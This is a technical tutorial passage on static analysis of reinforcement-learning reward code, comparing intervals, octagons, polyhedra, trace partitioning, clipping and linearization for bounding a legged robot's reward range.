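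The allowed pairs (d_prev, d) form a thin strip along the diagonal of a square. Six inequalities describe the strip, four for the square and two for the difference. It has six corners: (0, 0), (0.05, 0), (10, 9.95), (10, 10), (9.95, 10) and (0, 0.05). A linear expression reaches its maximum and minimum over a bounded polyhedron at corners. At these six corners, 5·(d_prev−d) equals 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.25, so the range is again [−0.25, 0.25].

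Polyhedra libraries traditionally keep both descriptions because some operations are easy in one and hard in the other. To apply a test such as x ≤ y, the analysis adds an inequality to the list. To join two bounded polyhedra, it pools their corners and takes the *convex hull*, the smallest polyhedron that contains both. For example, suppose x = y = 0 on one path through the code, while on the other x = 1 and y lies in [0, 2]. The pooled corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 2) form a triangle with area 1. The smallest octagon around the same states has area 1.5, and the smallest box has area 2. The triangle still contains points that neither path produces, such as (0.5, 0.5). This loss of precision matters most for reward code with if statements.

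*Projection* removes a variable that the analysis no longer needs. If the polyhedron is represented by its corners, the analysis deletes the variable's coordinate from each corner. If it is represented by inequalities, the analysis uses Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which pairs every upper limit on the variable with every lower limit. For example, it derives t₁ + t₂ ≤ 1 from t₃ ≥ 0 and t₃ ≤ 1 − t₁ − t₂. Ten upper limits and ten lower limits produce a hundred new inequalities. Many of these are usually redundant, and the analysis has to find and remove them.

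Converting between the two descriptions takes the most computation. The standard method, Chernikova's algorithm, adds one inequality at a time and updates the corners. For example, when it adds d_prev − d ≤ 0.05 to the square with corners (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 10), it discards (10, 0), which violates the new inequality. It then draws a line from (10, 0) to each remaining corner and adds the point where the line crosses the new boundary. The lines to (0, 0) and (10, 10) give the new corners (0.05, 0) and (10, 9.95). The line to (0, 10) gives (5.025, 4.975), which lies on the edge between the other two new points, so a good implementation removes it.

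The number of corners can grow exponentially. A box over n variables needs only 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners. Without F, the running example has 24 inputs. The strip for the two distances has six corners and the box for the other 22 inputs has 2²², so the polyhedron for all 24 has about 25 million. Program analysis produces boxes all the time, as Miné points out, so some implementations keep only the inequalities. Instead of the corners, they use linear programming, which finds the maximum of a linear expression under linear constraints, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination. This avoids storing millions of corners, but joins are slow because each one has to eliminate many variables.

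Reward code often allows a simpler approach. In the running example, no constraint or term links the two distances, d_prev and d, to any other input, so a tool can use a polyhedron with six corners for them and intervals for everything else without losing precision.

Even polyhedra cannot represent a curved set exactly. Miné's example is a disc, which has no best enclosing polygon because adding another side can always give a closer fit. For nonlinear assignments, polyhedra libraries use intervals or a linear approximation instead. Relational domains thus solve the dependency problem only for linear expressions. In the small neural network from the interval section, where two weighted sums of the same inputs rise and fall together, both octagons (with the best update) and polyhedra find the exact range of the difference, [1, 2], instead of [0, 3]. But the computed upper bound on exp(−x²)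 + exp(−(x−1)²) stays at 2 if the analysis bounds each exponential by an interval.

### Three time shares

The progress term needs a constraint on two variables, which suits octagons. Reward code can also depend on constraints that involve more variables. Suppose the simulator reports how the walking robot spent the last second: t₁ is the share of time on the left foot, t₂ the share on the right foot, and t₃ the share on both. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1. The reward code adds them up:

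```
s = t1 + t2
s = s + t3
```

The result is always 1. A programmer is unlikely to write this as a separate reward term, but the sum could appear as the part of a weighted sum where all three weights are equal.

Intervals know only that each share lies in [0, 1], so they bound s by 3.

An octagon can't store the equation t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 1, but it can store what the equation implies for each pair. Since no share is negative, any two sum to at most 1. For the statement s = t₁ + t₂, the analysis looks up the stored limit on t₁ + t₂ and gets s ≤ 1. The next statement adds t₃, which is also at most 1, so the bound becomes 2. The bound is loose because the octagon doesn't record that s can be 1 only when t₃ is 0. Without the lookup, Miné's fast rule, with strong closure after each statement, gives the even looser bounds s ≤ 1.5 and then s ≤ 2.5.

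To see how much better an octagon could do, add the limits on all three pairs:

(t₁ + t₂) + (t₂ + t₃) + (t₁ + t₃) ≤ 3.

The left side is twice the sum of the shares, so the sum is at most 1.5. No method can derive a smaller upper bound from this octagon, because it contains the point where all three shares are 0.5. The best octagon update reaches this bound even if it handles one statement at a time. After s = t1 + t2, it computes the largest value of s + t3 that the old octagon allows, which is 1.5, and stores it. The next statement assigns s + t3 to s, so s is at most 1.5.

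Polyhedra store the original equation, t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = 1. After the first assignment, s = t₁ + t₂, so s + t₃ = 1. The next statement adds t₃ to s, which makes the old value of s equal to the new value minus t₃. The analysis therefore replaces s with s − t₃ in this equation. The t₃ terms cancel, leaving s = 1.

| Method | Range for s | Memory | Time per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 3] | proportional to n | proportional to n |
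| Octagon, looking up stored sums | [0, 2] | proportional to n² | up to n³ |
| Octagon, best update | [0, 1.5] | proportional to n² | many linear programs |
| Polyhedra | [1, 1] | exponential | exponential |

n is the number of variables, and the complexities are worst-case. The polyhedra entries are based on what Miné reports from practice. In theory, a polygon can have any number of sides even with only two variables.

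The lower bounds differ too. The limits on pairs allow all three shares to be 0, so even the best octagon update can't show that s is positive. The gap between the upper bounds grows with the number of shares. With ten shares, the upper bound is 10 using intervals, 5 using the best octagon update, and 1 using polyhedra.

*Template domains*, which Sankaranarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2005, can close this gap with less computation than general polyhedra. The user chooses a list of linear expressions before the analysis starts, and the analysis computes a limit for each by linear programming. Boxes, zones and octagons are special cases with a fixed list. For the time shares, adding t₁ + t₂ + t₃ to the octagon's list is enough for the analysis to show that s + t₃ equals 1 after the first assignment, so the final range is [1, 1]. It is hard to know in advance which expressions will be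 useful. Miné considers the expressions in the program itself obvious candidates, and in reward code a designer may already know which inputs have to add up to a constant.

### Why libraries do not compute the best update

Computing the best octagon after an assignment takes one linear program for each limit. Octagons over n variables have 2n² different limits, so 25 variables mean 1,250 linear programs. A careful implementation can skip limits that don't involve the assigned variable, but that still leaves 98 linear programs at every assignment, so libraries use rules that need less computation.

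*Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation* (Gomber, Banerjee and Singh, 2026) includes an example of this loss of precision in ELINA, a library of numerical domains. The analysis reaches the assignment x = x − y with an octagon that contains x ≤ 10, 1 ≤ y ≤ 11 and x − y ≤ −1. The new x is therefore at most −1. ELINA does not use the stored limit on the difference and instead subtracts the intervals, which gives x ≤ 9, so it fails to prove that x never becomes positive. The assignment has the same form as the subtraction in the progress term, so a reward analyzer built on such a library could return ±50 even after the programmer has supplied the 0.05 limit.

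The paper proposes a search that starts from the interval answer and improves it step by step. The idea is easiest to see on the progress term. For every allowed state, 0.05 − (d_prev − d) is at least 0. Multiplying it by some λ ≥ 0 and adding it to d_prev − d can therefore only increase the value. So the maximum over the box of

(d_prev − d) + λ·(0.05 − (d_prev − d))

is a sound upper bound on d_prev − d, whatever λ is. For λ between 0 and 1, this maximum equals 10·(1−λ) + 0.05·λ. At λ = 0 it is 10, the interval answer. At λ = 0.5 it is 5.025, and at λ = 1 it is 0.05, the exact answer. With several stored constraints there is one λ for each. In the time-share example, setting λ to 0.5 for each of the three pairs gives the bound of 1.5.

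The search adjusts these multipliers by gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves the bound fastest. Every permitted choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, so the analysis can stop whenever it runs out of time. For linear assignments, some choice always gives the best bound, but gradient ascent may not find it.

Gomber and colleagues tested the method on 57 benchmark programs with nonlinear arithmetic, which were general programs, not reward code. The analyzer computed a zone or an octagon at the start of each block of code, 237 in total for each domain. The first comparison used the new method only for linear assignments, because linear programming can compute the exact answer for those.

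| Method | Zones | Octagons |
|---|---|---|
| ELINA with its interval fallback | about 20 s | about 20 s |
| Gradient search, 5 steps | 72 s | 111 s |
| Exact linear programming | 230 s | 350 s |

After five gradient steps, the search matched the result of exact linear programming at all 237 places, in about a third of the time. Picking the multipliers at random did not improve on the starting point. The search gave tighter bounds than ELINA for 121 of the 237 zones and 59 of the octagons.

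Some of this gain comes from merging consecutive assignments into one block before the analysis, which the tool does if their combined effect is at most quadratic. In one of the paper's examples, x − y = 20 and the code executes x = x + y followed by y = 2·y. Afterwards x − y is still 20, but between the two statements the relation is x − 2y = 20. An octagon can't store that relation, so analysing the statements separately loses it, even with the best update for each. Merging them avoids the intermediate state. Merging would also tighten the bound for the version of the progress term that multiplies first. As a single assignment, it becomes 5·d_prev − 5·d, and the best octagon update returns ±0.25 instead of ±40.05.

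When Gomber and colleagues also applied the method to quadratic assignments, it tightened 135 of the 237 zones and 113 of the octagons. For polyhedra, they left out eight programs because of numerical overflows in ELINA, and the method tightened 45 of the remaining 195 results. Nobody knows how close these results are to the best possible, because there was no reliable exact method for quadratic assignments to compare them with. A reward designer also can't tell from these counts how much tighter a bound would get, because a limit that moves from 50 to 0.25 counts the same as one that moves from 50 to 49.9.

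The running times are more encouraging for reward code. Even exact linear programming with octagons took only about six seconds per program on average. Speed also matters less here than for an analyzer that has to process millions of lines, because a reward function is usually short and the designer needs its bound only once before each training run. If reward functions take about as long to analyze as the benchmark programs, a tool for reward code could compute the best octagon update at every linear assignment.

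## Branches and clipping

In the previous sections, every statement ran on every input. Height penalties and bonuses apply only to some inputs, so the analysis must compute which inputs reach each statement.

### Filter, analyse, join

Suppose a program does S₁ if a condition c holds and S₂ otherwise. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, describe how Astrée, an analyzer for C programs such as flight-control software, handles such a statement:

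1. It filters the current description by c, which removes states that fail the test, and analyses S₁ on the rest.
2. It filters the original description by the opposite of c and analyses S₂ on the rest.
3. It joins the two results.

The penalty for a low torso in the running example could look like this:

```
p = 0
if z < 0.8:
    p = p - 1
```

The input box has z in [0, 2]. The test narrows z to [0, 0.8], and p becomes −1. The opposite test narrows z to [0.8, 2], and p stays 0. After the join, z lies in [0, 2] again and p in [−1, 0]. Both halves include 0.8 because a box stores closed intervals, and this overlap is sound.

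To filter by "a and b", the analysis filters by a and then by b. For "a or b", it filters by each condition separately and joins the results. If a filter leaves no states, no allowed input reaches that branch, and the analysis can skip it.

Reward code often expresses a branch as multiplication by a mask, a number that is 1 where a condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Training software simulates many robots at once (4,096 by default in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py*), and masks let programmers avoid a separate if statement for each robot. For example, LeggedGym-Ex multiplies a reward for long steps by a mask that is 1 only if the commanded speed exceeds 0.2. Interval arithmetic handles masks poorly. For x in [−5, 5], it gives x·[x > 0] the range [−5, 5]·[0, 1] = [−5, 5]. If the analyzer first translates the mask into an if statement, the filter narrows x to [0, 5] before the join with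 0, which gives the exact range, [0, 5].

The function where(c, a, b), which returns a if c holds and b otherwise, needs the same translation. Array libraries compute both a and b for every robot before they choose. An analysis that copies this order bounds where(x > 0.5, 1/x, 2) by [0.2, ∞] for x in [0, 5], because it divides by an interval that contains 0. If it filters x by the condition before dividing, it gets the exact range, [0.2, 2].

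### A test on a copy

A filter on a box narrows only the variables in the test. Miné shows the consequence with a program that computes an absolute value, for X in [−10, 20]:

```
Y = X
if Y <= 0:
    Y = -X
```

The test narrows Y to [−10, 0]. But a box doesn't record that X and Y are equal, so X keeps its full interval and −X lies in [−20, 10]. On the other path, Y lies in [0, 20]. The join is [−20, 20], although the true range is [0, 20]. If the programmer had written `Y = -Y`, intervals would have given the exact range, because the test had already narrowed Y.

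Such copies are common in reward code. A sample reward in the LeggedGym-Ex documentation copies the robot's height from a simulator array to a variable called `base_height`. If the code later tested `base_height` and then used the height in the array, a box analysis would narrow the bounds on `base_height` but not those on the array value.

Miné's remedy is *symbolic constant propagation*. Alongside the box, the analysis keeps a list of the last expression the program assigned to each variable. The list contains Y = X, so the analysis can replace the test Y ≤ 0 with X ≤ 0. This narrows X to [−10, 0] and −X to [0, 10]. The analysis should also apply the original test, because otherwise Y would keep its full interval on the path that skips the assignment. With both tests, the join is exactly [0, 20].

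If the program overwrites X, the analysis must remove the entry Y = X from the list. At a join, the analysis keeps an entry only if it holds on both paths. Here, Y equals −X on one path and X on the other, so the analysis drops the entry for Y.

Octagons and polyhedra can store Y = X as a constraint and also find [0, 20], but they take more time and memory. Miné added symbolic constant propagation and linearization to Astrée and ran it on five programs. On a 70,000-line program, alarms about possible run-time errors fell from 391 to 0. The analysis time also fell, from 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 16 minutes, because the analysis needed fewer rounds to handle the loops. On a 9,500-line program, alarms stayed at 8 and the time rose from 90 to 160 seconds. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of symbolic constant propagation from those of linearization.

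### Two tests that cannot both hold

The height term also has a penalty for a high torso:

```
if z > 1.2:
    p = p - 1
```

The torso can't be both below 0.8 and above 1.2, so p is never less than −1. But the analysis may have lost this fact when it joined the two paths of the first test.

**Intervals.** After the first test, z lies in [0, 2] and p in [−1, 0]. The second test narrows z to [1.2, 2] but leaves p unchanged, so subtracting 1 from p gives [−2, −1]. The lower bound on the height term is −2.

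**Octagons.** The states after the first test form two line segments. On one, p = −1 and z lies in [0, 0.8], so z − p is at most 1.8. On the other, p = 0 and z lies in [0.8, 2], so z − p is at most 2. The octagon that contains both segments therefore stores z − p ≤ 2. The second test adds z ≥ 1.2, which implies p ≥ −0.8. Subtracting 1 then gives a lower bound of −1.8.

**Polyhedra.** The convex hull of the two segments is a quadrilateral. One of its edges runs from z = 0.8, p = −1 to z = 2, p = 0, which gives the constraint p ≥ −(2 − z)/1.2. For z ≥ 1.2, p is therefore at least −2/3, so the lower bound is about −1.67. The bound is loose because the hull includes the state z = 1.2, p = −2/3, which the code never produces. This state is a weighted average of a crouching robot and one that is far too high.

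**Trace partitioning** postpones the join and analyses the rest of the code separately for each path. On the path where z < 0.8, p is −1 and z lies in [0, 0.8], so no state passes the test z > 1.2. On the other path, p starts at 0 and the second test can take it no lower than −1. The join at the end gives the exact bounds, [−1, 0].

The next table adds the exact ranges of the other terms to show the effect on the whole reward.

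| Method | Lower bound on the height term | Lower bound on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 | −2.575 |
| Octagons | −1.8 | −2.375 |
| Polyhedra | −1.667 | −2.242 |
| Trace partitioning | −1 | −1.575 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the interval bound allows a return of about −257, while the true reward range allows about −157.

The octagon's small advantage over intervals depends on the input box. If z could reach 2.2, the octagon would store z − p ≤ 2.2 and its lower bound would be −2, the same as with intervals. The octagon also loses its advantage if the simulator measures height in centimetres. The polyhedral bound doesn't depend on the unit, but it also weakens as the box grows, to about −1.96 with z up to 10.

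The programmer can avoid the problem by writing `elif z > 1.2`. The second test then runs only if the first one failed, so each path subtracts at most 1, and plain intervals return [−1, 0]. *Succinct Representations for Abstract Interpretation* (Henry, Monniaux and Moy, 2012) gives a similar example, a loop that limits how much a signal can change per step. The loop has two separate if statements and therefore four paths, one of which is impossible. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra all fail to bound the signal. If the loop uses else-if instead, intervals find the expected range, from −100,000 to 100,000.

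### The cost of keeping paths apart

Intervals, octagons and polyhedra all describe *convex* sets. If a convex set contains two states, it also contains every state on the line between them. So none of these domains can express "either p = −1 and z ≤ 0.8, or p = 0 and z ≥ 0.8".

The values that a join adds between two branches can also make a later calculation less precise. In an example by Miné, X lies in [10, 20] and the program negates it if a second variable is 1. The join of [−20, −10] and [10, 20] is [−20, 20], so the analyzer can no longer prove that X isn't 0. *Abstract Interpretation of Temporal Safety Effects of Higher Order Programs* (2024) describes the same failure for a variable that is either 1 or −1. If reward code divided by such a variable, for example to account for the direction of travel, it would never divide by zero, but the bound on the result would be infinite.

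Trace partitioning solves this by analysing the program as if each branch had its own copy of the code that follows. But k tests in a row can create 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a million for twenty tests. According to Blanchet and colleagues, Astrée therefore uses trace partitioning only in a few functions that the user selects, and merges the cases when the function returns.

Merging the cases at the end of each function could make the bound too loose in reward code. If each height penalty had its own method, as reward terms do in LeggedGym-Ex, each method would return a value in [−1, 0], and the analysis would again compute a lower bound of −2 for the sum. The analysis has to keep the cases separate until it has added every term that tests z.

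Reward code rarely needs all 2ᵏ cases. If all k tests compare the same variable with constants, the constants divide its range into at most k + 1 pieces, not counting the cut points. The two height tests, for example, produce three possible cases instead of four. If two terms have no variables in common, the analysis can join the cases of each term before adding them, because adding the ranges of such terms loses no precision.

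The analysis can also split the input box in advance, which Miné calls state partitioning. For the height term, it would run three times, with z in [0, 0.8], [0.8, 1.2] and [1.2, 2]. Intervals are exact on each piece, and joining the three results gives [−1, 0]. The number of pieces is known from the start, but someone has to choose where to cut. The constants in the reward code's tests are a good first choice.

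Another approach is to analyze only the paths that would change the result. Henry and colleagues find these paths with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. For the height term, the method would start with an empty range and use the solver to find an input whose penalty lies outside it. Suppose the solver returns z = 0.5. The analysis follows that input's path and expands the range to include −1. If the next input is z = 1, the range becomes [−1, 0]. The solver then finds no input whose penalty lies outside the range, so the analysis can stop without examining the path for z > 1.2. This search also takes exponential time in the worst case.

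*Computing Maximum Fixed Point Solutions over Feasible Paths in Data Flow Analyses* (2022) instead separates values according to which paths are impossible. The height term has only one impossible path, the one that passes both tests.

Reward code may also store the result of a test and use it much later:

```
low = z < 0.8
...
if low:
    p = p - 1
```

With a box, knowing that `low` is true does not narrow the bounds on z. Blanchet and colleagues handle this with decision trees, which store a separate box for each combination of true and false flags. The number of combinations doubles with each added flag. The analysis became very slow when the tool grouped up to 36 flags together, but the team got good results by limiting each group to three.

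### Sparse bonuses

A sparse bonus is a large reward that the robot gets only in a small set of states. For example, let d be the distance to a goal, between 0 and 1, and consider this reward:

```
r = -d
if d < 0.05:
    r = r + 10
```

Interval analysis returns [−1, 10]. Both ends are correct, but the reward r can't take most of the values between them, such as 5. It lies between −1 and −0.05 without the bonus and between 9.95 and 10 with it, and these two ranges cover only about 9% of the computed interval.

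The reward 10 − 11d has the same output range, but training with it would be very different. This reward rises steadily from −1 to 10 as the robot approaches the goal, while the sparse version rises by less than 1 and then jumps by 10. A designer who sees only [−1, 10] can't tell the two rewards apart. An analysis that keeps the sparse version's two paths separate already has a range for each, so it can print both before joining them.

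The two ranges can also give a tighter bound on the return than the joined interval. With γ = 0.99, an upper bound of 10 on every reward limits the return to 1,000. If the episode ends as soon as the robot earns the bonus, all earlier rewards are negative, so the return is at most 10. This bound depends on the range without the bonus, which can't be recovered from the joined interval.

Filtering can also show that a bonus can't be earned. If the input box had d in [0.1, 1], perhaps because the simulator measures d from the centre of a bulky robot, the test d < 0.05 would leave no states. The tool could then report with certainty that no allowed input earns the bonus. If some states remain, the robot still may not be able to earn the bonus, because the filter may have kept states that the code can't produce, or the simulator may never reach the states that the code can produce.

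### Clip, min and max

For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], the rules for the smaller and the larger of two numbers are

min(x, y) ∈ [min(a, c), min(b, d)] and max(x, y) ∈ [max(a, c), max(b, d)].

Both rules are exact if x and y vary independently. If they share a variable, the dependency problem returns. For x in [−5, 5], the rule for max gives max(x, −x) the range [−5, 5], although max(x, −x) is the absolute value of x and so is never negative. Treating max as a branch avoids this loss of precision. The condition x ≥ −x is equivalent to x ≥ 0, so each path returns a value in [0, 5].

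Clipping x to the interval from lo to hi means computing min(max(x, lo), hi). The result never falls when x rises, so the analysis only has to clip the two endpoints:

clip([a, b], lo, hi) = [clip(a, lo, hi), clip(b, lo, hi)].

If a and b are the exact limits of x, the new endpoints are exact too, even if x skips some values in between. This also works for infinite endpoints, which is why the contact term in the running example has a finite range.

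A programmer can therefore guarantee a finite bound by clipping the total reward. If the running example ended with clip(r, −1, 1), the computed range would be [−1, 1] even if the analysis had failed on every term. In the interval section, the ordinary multiplication rule gave the speed term an upper bound of e¹⁴⁴. The final clip would hide this loose bound from the user by reducing the total's upper bound to 1.

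The clip can also hide saturation, a problem in the reward itself. If a robot moves at exactly the commanded speed and the right height, with its motors at zero, no contact force and no progress towards the goal, it gets 1 for speed and between 0.447 and 0.894 for direction. The total is always above 1, so the clipped reward is always 1 and the robot gains nothing by turning the right way. Similarly, clipping the sparse reward to [−1, 1] would cut its bonus from about 10 to 1, much like the faulty treasure reward in Treasure Grid.

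For this reason, a tool should also report the range before the clip. If that range lies between lo and hi, the clip never changes anything. If it lies entirely above hi, the reward is constant. If only part of it lies above hi, some inputs may saturate, but the range doesn't prove that they do, because it may be loose. In the running example, the range is [−1.575, 2.144] before the clip and [−1, 1] after it. The first range is tight, so some inputs saturate at each end.

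Reinforcement learning libraries also offer clipping outside the reward function. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* takes optional lower and upper limits, clips the reward and updates the environment's declared reward specification to match. A tool that analyzes only the reward function would leave out this clip, so its range would be sound but wider than the range the training algorithm receives.

### Clipping the total at zero

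LeggedGym-Ex has an option, `only_positive_rewards`, that replaces the sum of the reward terms with 0 if it is negative. The option is on by default. With it, the running example's output range would change from [−1.575, 2.144] to [0, 2.144].

If most rewards are negative, a robot may increase its return by falling over early, because it then collects fewer of them. Clipping negative rewards to zero removes this incentive, because ending an episode early can't increase the return when no reward is negative.

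But the clip also removes the differences between bad states. Suppose the robot in the running example is crouching, moves at a speed far from the command and makes no progress. The height penalty is 1 and the direction term is at most 0.894, so the total is negative whatever the motors do. The clipped reward stays at 0 even if the effort penalty falls from 0.272 to 0 or the contact penalty is removed, so the reward at that step doesn't encourage the policy to reduce either penalty. The designer can use the lower bound before the clip, −1.575, to see how much of the penalty the clip can remove. The lower bound after the clip doesn't show this, because it would still be 0 if the penalties were much larger.

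The clip also hides some differences between analysis methods. Before the clip, intervals give the running example a lower bound of −2.575 and trace partitioning gives −1.575, but after it both give 0. The analysis can therefore bound the final reward tightly without separating the two height tests, but it must separate them to determine how large the hidden penalties are.

The analyzer must also apply the clip at the right point in the program. LeggedGym-Ex leaves the penalty for ending an episode out of the terms it sums before clipping. If the code adds such a penalty after the clip, the final reward can be negative. For example, if a penalty of 1 applies only at steps where the robot falls, the range becomes [−1, 2.144], even though the option's name implies positive rewards.

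## Products, ratios and norms

Reward code often multiplies two quantities that both depend on the state, such as a bonus and a factor that phases it in. It also divides by lengths, as in the running example's direction term x/√(x²+y²). Octagons and polyhedra store only linear constraints, so an analysis has to approximate both operations.

### Why flat faces cannot follow a product

Suppose the code computes p = x·y for x and y in [0, 1]. The possible states form a curved surface above the unit square, which a polyhedron can enclose but not match. The smallest polyhedron that contains it is a tetrahedron with four faces:

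p ≥ 0, p ≥ x + y − 1, p ≤ x, p ≤ y.

At x = y = 0.5 the product is 0.25, but the tetrahedron allows any p from 0 to 0.5. An octagon is looser because it can't store the second inequality, which involves three variables. It therefore allows p = 0 even at x = y = 1.

Every box of x and y has four such faces, called the McCormick planes. The largest gap between the upper and lower planes is proportional to the product of the widths of the two ranges, so halving both ranges cuts the gap to a quarter.

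### Linearization

Miné uses a simpler approximation, *linearization*, which replaces a nonlinear expression by a linear one with interval coefficients. The result is an *interval affine form*:

[a₀, b₀] + [a₁, b₁]·V₁ + … + [aₙ, bₙ]·Vₙ

Each interval stands for some unknown number inside it. To add or subtract two forms, the analysis adds or subtracts their coefficients. To multiply two forms, it replaces one with its range and multiplies every coefficient of the other by that interval. To divide, it replaces the denominator with its range.

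For example, suppose a reward pays for speed v but deducts a fraction f of it for slipping, so the code computes v − f·v. Let v lie in [0, 5] and f in [0, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic returns [0, 5] − [0, 1] = [−1, 5]. Linearization replaces f by its range and collects the two uses of v:

v − [0, 0.2]·v = [0.8, 1]·v

The range of this form is [0, 5], which is exact.

Relational domains can also store constraints derived from the linear form. If T lies in [−1, 1], octagons with linearization can show that X = T·Y lies between −Y and Y for non-negative Y. An interval analysis would keep only constant bounds on X. Polyhedra require variable coefficients to be single numbers, so Miné replaces each interval coefficient with its midpoint and moves the remainder into the constant term. For Y in [0, 0.1], the form [0, 1]·Y becomes 0.5·Y + [−0.05, 0.05]. This step can lose precision, since the first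 form is never negative but the second can be as low as −0.05.

### A blended reward

Sometimes a designer wants one reward far from the goal and another close to it, with a smooth transition. The code can blend them with a gate X that moves from 0 to 1:

T = XY − XZ + Z

Miné uses the linear interpolation T = XY − XZ + Z, with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 0.1] and Z in [0, 0.2]. The reward T is Z at X = 0 and Y at X = 1. T is a weighted average of Y and Z, so its true range is [0, 0.2]. Interval arithmetic treats the three terms as independent and returns [−0.2, 0.3].

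Linearization has to replace one factor in each product, which leaves four choices:

| Replaced in XY | Replaced in XZ | Linear form | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | [0, 1]·Y + [0, 1]·Z | [0, 0.3] |
| Y | X | [0, 0.1]·X + [0, 1]·Z | [0, 0.3] |
| X | Z | [0, 1]·Y + [−0.2, 0]·X + Z | [−0.2, 0.3] |
| Y | Z | [−0.2, 0.1]·X + Z | [−0.2, 0.3] |

Miné describes several strategies for choosing which factor of each product to replace with its range. The analysis can try every combination and intersect the results, but k products have 2ᵏ combinations. It can replace the factor with the narrower range, which takes little computation and works well when one factor is nearly constant. In the blend, this strategy replaces Y and Z and does no better than plain intervals. A third strategy keeps variables that also occur elsewhere in the expression, in the hope that they cancel. This worked for v − f·v,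 but in the blend it may keep X and again return [−0.2, 0.3]. The last strategy replaces the fewest variables needed to give every term the same degree. In the blend it replaces X, so every remaining term is linear in Y or Z and the lower bound is 0.

None of the four choices gives the upper bound of 0.2. In the first row, the two intervals [0, 1] stand for X and 1 − X. These two values always sum to 1, but the form allows both to be 1 at once.

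The McCormick planes do find it. One of them gives XY ≤ 0.1·X, and another gives XZ ≥ Z + 0.2·X − 0.2. Therefore

T ≤ 0.1·X − (Z + 0.2·X − 0.2) + Z = 0.2 − 0.1·X ≤ 0.2.

The lower bound T ≥ 0 follows from XY ≥ 0 and XZ ≤ Z. Passing all the planes to a linear program gives the exact range.

Using all the planes at once takes more time. *GEAR* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver for nonlinear optimization that keeps only one plane for each product and direction, so it can bound thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It picks the plane with the best worst-case value on the box. On [−5, −1] × [−5, −2], this choice raises the lower bound on xy from −10 to the exact value, 2. But the rule is applied to each product separately. For the upper bound on T, it selects XZ ≥ 0 over XZ ≥ Z + 0.2·X − 0.2, because the second plane can drop to −0.2. The rule alone therefore gives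 T ≤ 0.3, the same bound as linearization.

Evidence that linearization helps in practice comes from avionics software. In the Astrée experiment from the section on branches, Miné also tested larger programs. Linearization and symbolic constant propagation together reduced alarms from 141 to 1 on a program with 226,000 lines and from 282 to 0 on one with 400,000, while memory use barely changed. Astrée computed each interval from the original expression, from the linearized one, and from the linearized one after substitution, then combined the results. A reward analyzer could do the same with little overhead. However, the experiment counted possible run-time errors, not how much tighter a reward bound would be.

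### The direction term

Linearization does little to tighten the bounds on ratios, because it always replaces the denominator with its range. In the direction term x/√(x² + y²), x and y lie in [1, 2], so x² + y² lies in [2, 8] and its square root lies in about [1.414, 2.828]. Dividing [1, 2] by this interval gives about [0.354, 1.414], and linearization gives the same range. The true range is about [0.447, 0.894].

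The upper bound can't be reached because it combines x = 2 in the numerator with x = 1 in the denominator. It also exceeds 1, which the term can't do because it is the cosine of an angle. Even with exact bounds on every other term, this loss of precision widens the range of the whole reward from about [−1.575, 2.144] to about [−1.668, 2.664].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by x removes the repeated variable:

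x/√(x²+y²) = 1/√(1+(y/x)²) for x > 0

Now y/x lies in [0.5, 2], its square in [0.25, 4], and √(1 + (y/x)²) in [1.118, 2.236]. The reciprocal lies in [0.447, 0.894], which is exact. The identity holds only for positive x, because for negative x the left side is negative and the right side is positive.

An analyzer can search for such rewrites automatically. Coward, Constantinides and Drane do this in *Abstract Interpretation on E-Graphs* (2022) with an e-graph, a data structure that compactly stores many equivalent versions of an expression. Their program applies 23 rewrite rules, bounds every version with interval arithmetic and intersects the bounds. Every version has the same value, so the intersection is sound.

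This can work even if no single version is good enough. Suppose a reward compares the forces on two feet by (x−y)/(x+y), with x in [0, 1] and y in [1, 2]. Coward and colleagues bound three versions of this expression:

| Version | Interval bound |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2y/(x+y) | [−3, 1/3] |
| (x−y)/(x+y) | [−2, 0] |
| 2x/(x+y) − 1 | [−1, 1] |

The intersection is [−1, 0], the exact range.

The result still depends on the rules. For x/(x+y) with both variables in [1, 2], the program narrowed the range from [1/4, 1] to [1/4, 3/4], while the true range is [1/3, 2/3]. It did not find the equivalent form 1/(1 + y/x), which uses each variable once.

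Many rewrites are valid only under a condition, such as x > 0 for the direction term. In a companion paper, *Combining E-Graphs with Abstract Interpretation*, Coward, Constantinides and Drane (2022) use the computed intervals to check these conditions. Tighter intervals allow more rewrites, which can tighten the intervals further.

### Dividing by a range that contains zero

The direction term is easy to bound partly because its input box excludes the origin. A more realistic box has x and y in [−1, 1]. The length √(x²+y²) then lies in [0, 1.414], and interval division by it gives [−∞, ∞]. The true values still lie in [−1, 1], except at the origin, where the code divides 0 by 0.

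If the analyzer treats x·x as an ordinary product, it fails even earlier, because the multiplication rule gives x² + y² the range [−2, 2] and the square root is undefined for negative values. GEAR has the same restriction. Zhou and colleagues require a proof that the argument of a square root is non-negative and that a denominator doesn't cross zero. Without that proof, the solver has to split the range, rewrite the expression or reject the problem.

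Programmers often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero:

```
r_direction = x / (sqrt(x**2 + y**2) + 1e-8)
```

With the constant, the interval bound is finite, but it is about ±100,000,000. Shrinking the input box tightens the bound only slowly, because the ratio depends on the vector's direction and not on its length. The pieces of the box around the origin must shrink to about 10⁻⁸ before their bounds fall to about 1. Without the constant, any piece that contains the origin has an infinite bound, however small the piece is.

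A special rule solves the problem by returning [−1, 1] whenever the analyzer recognizes a component divided by the vector's length, since the length √(x²+y²) is never less than |x|. Alternatively, the programmer can clip the result to [−1, 1], which changes the reward by no more than a rounding error. If the code doesn't add a constant to the denominator, the tool should still warn about division by zero at the origin, because array libraries return "not a number" for 0/0 and clipping usually leaves that value unchanged.

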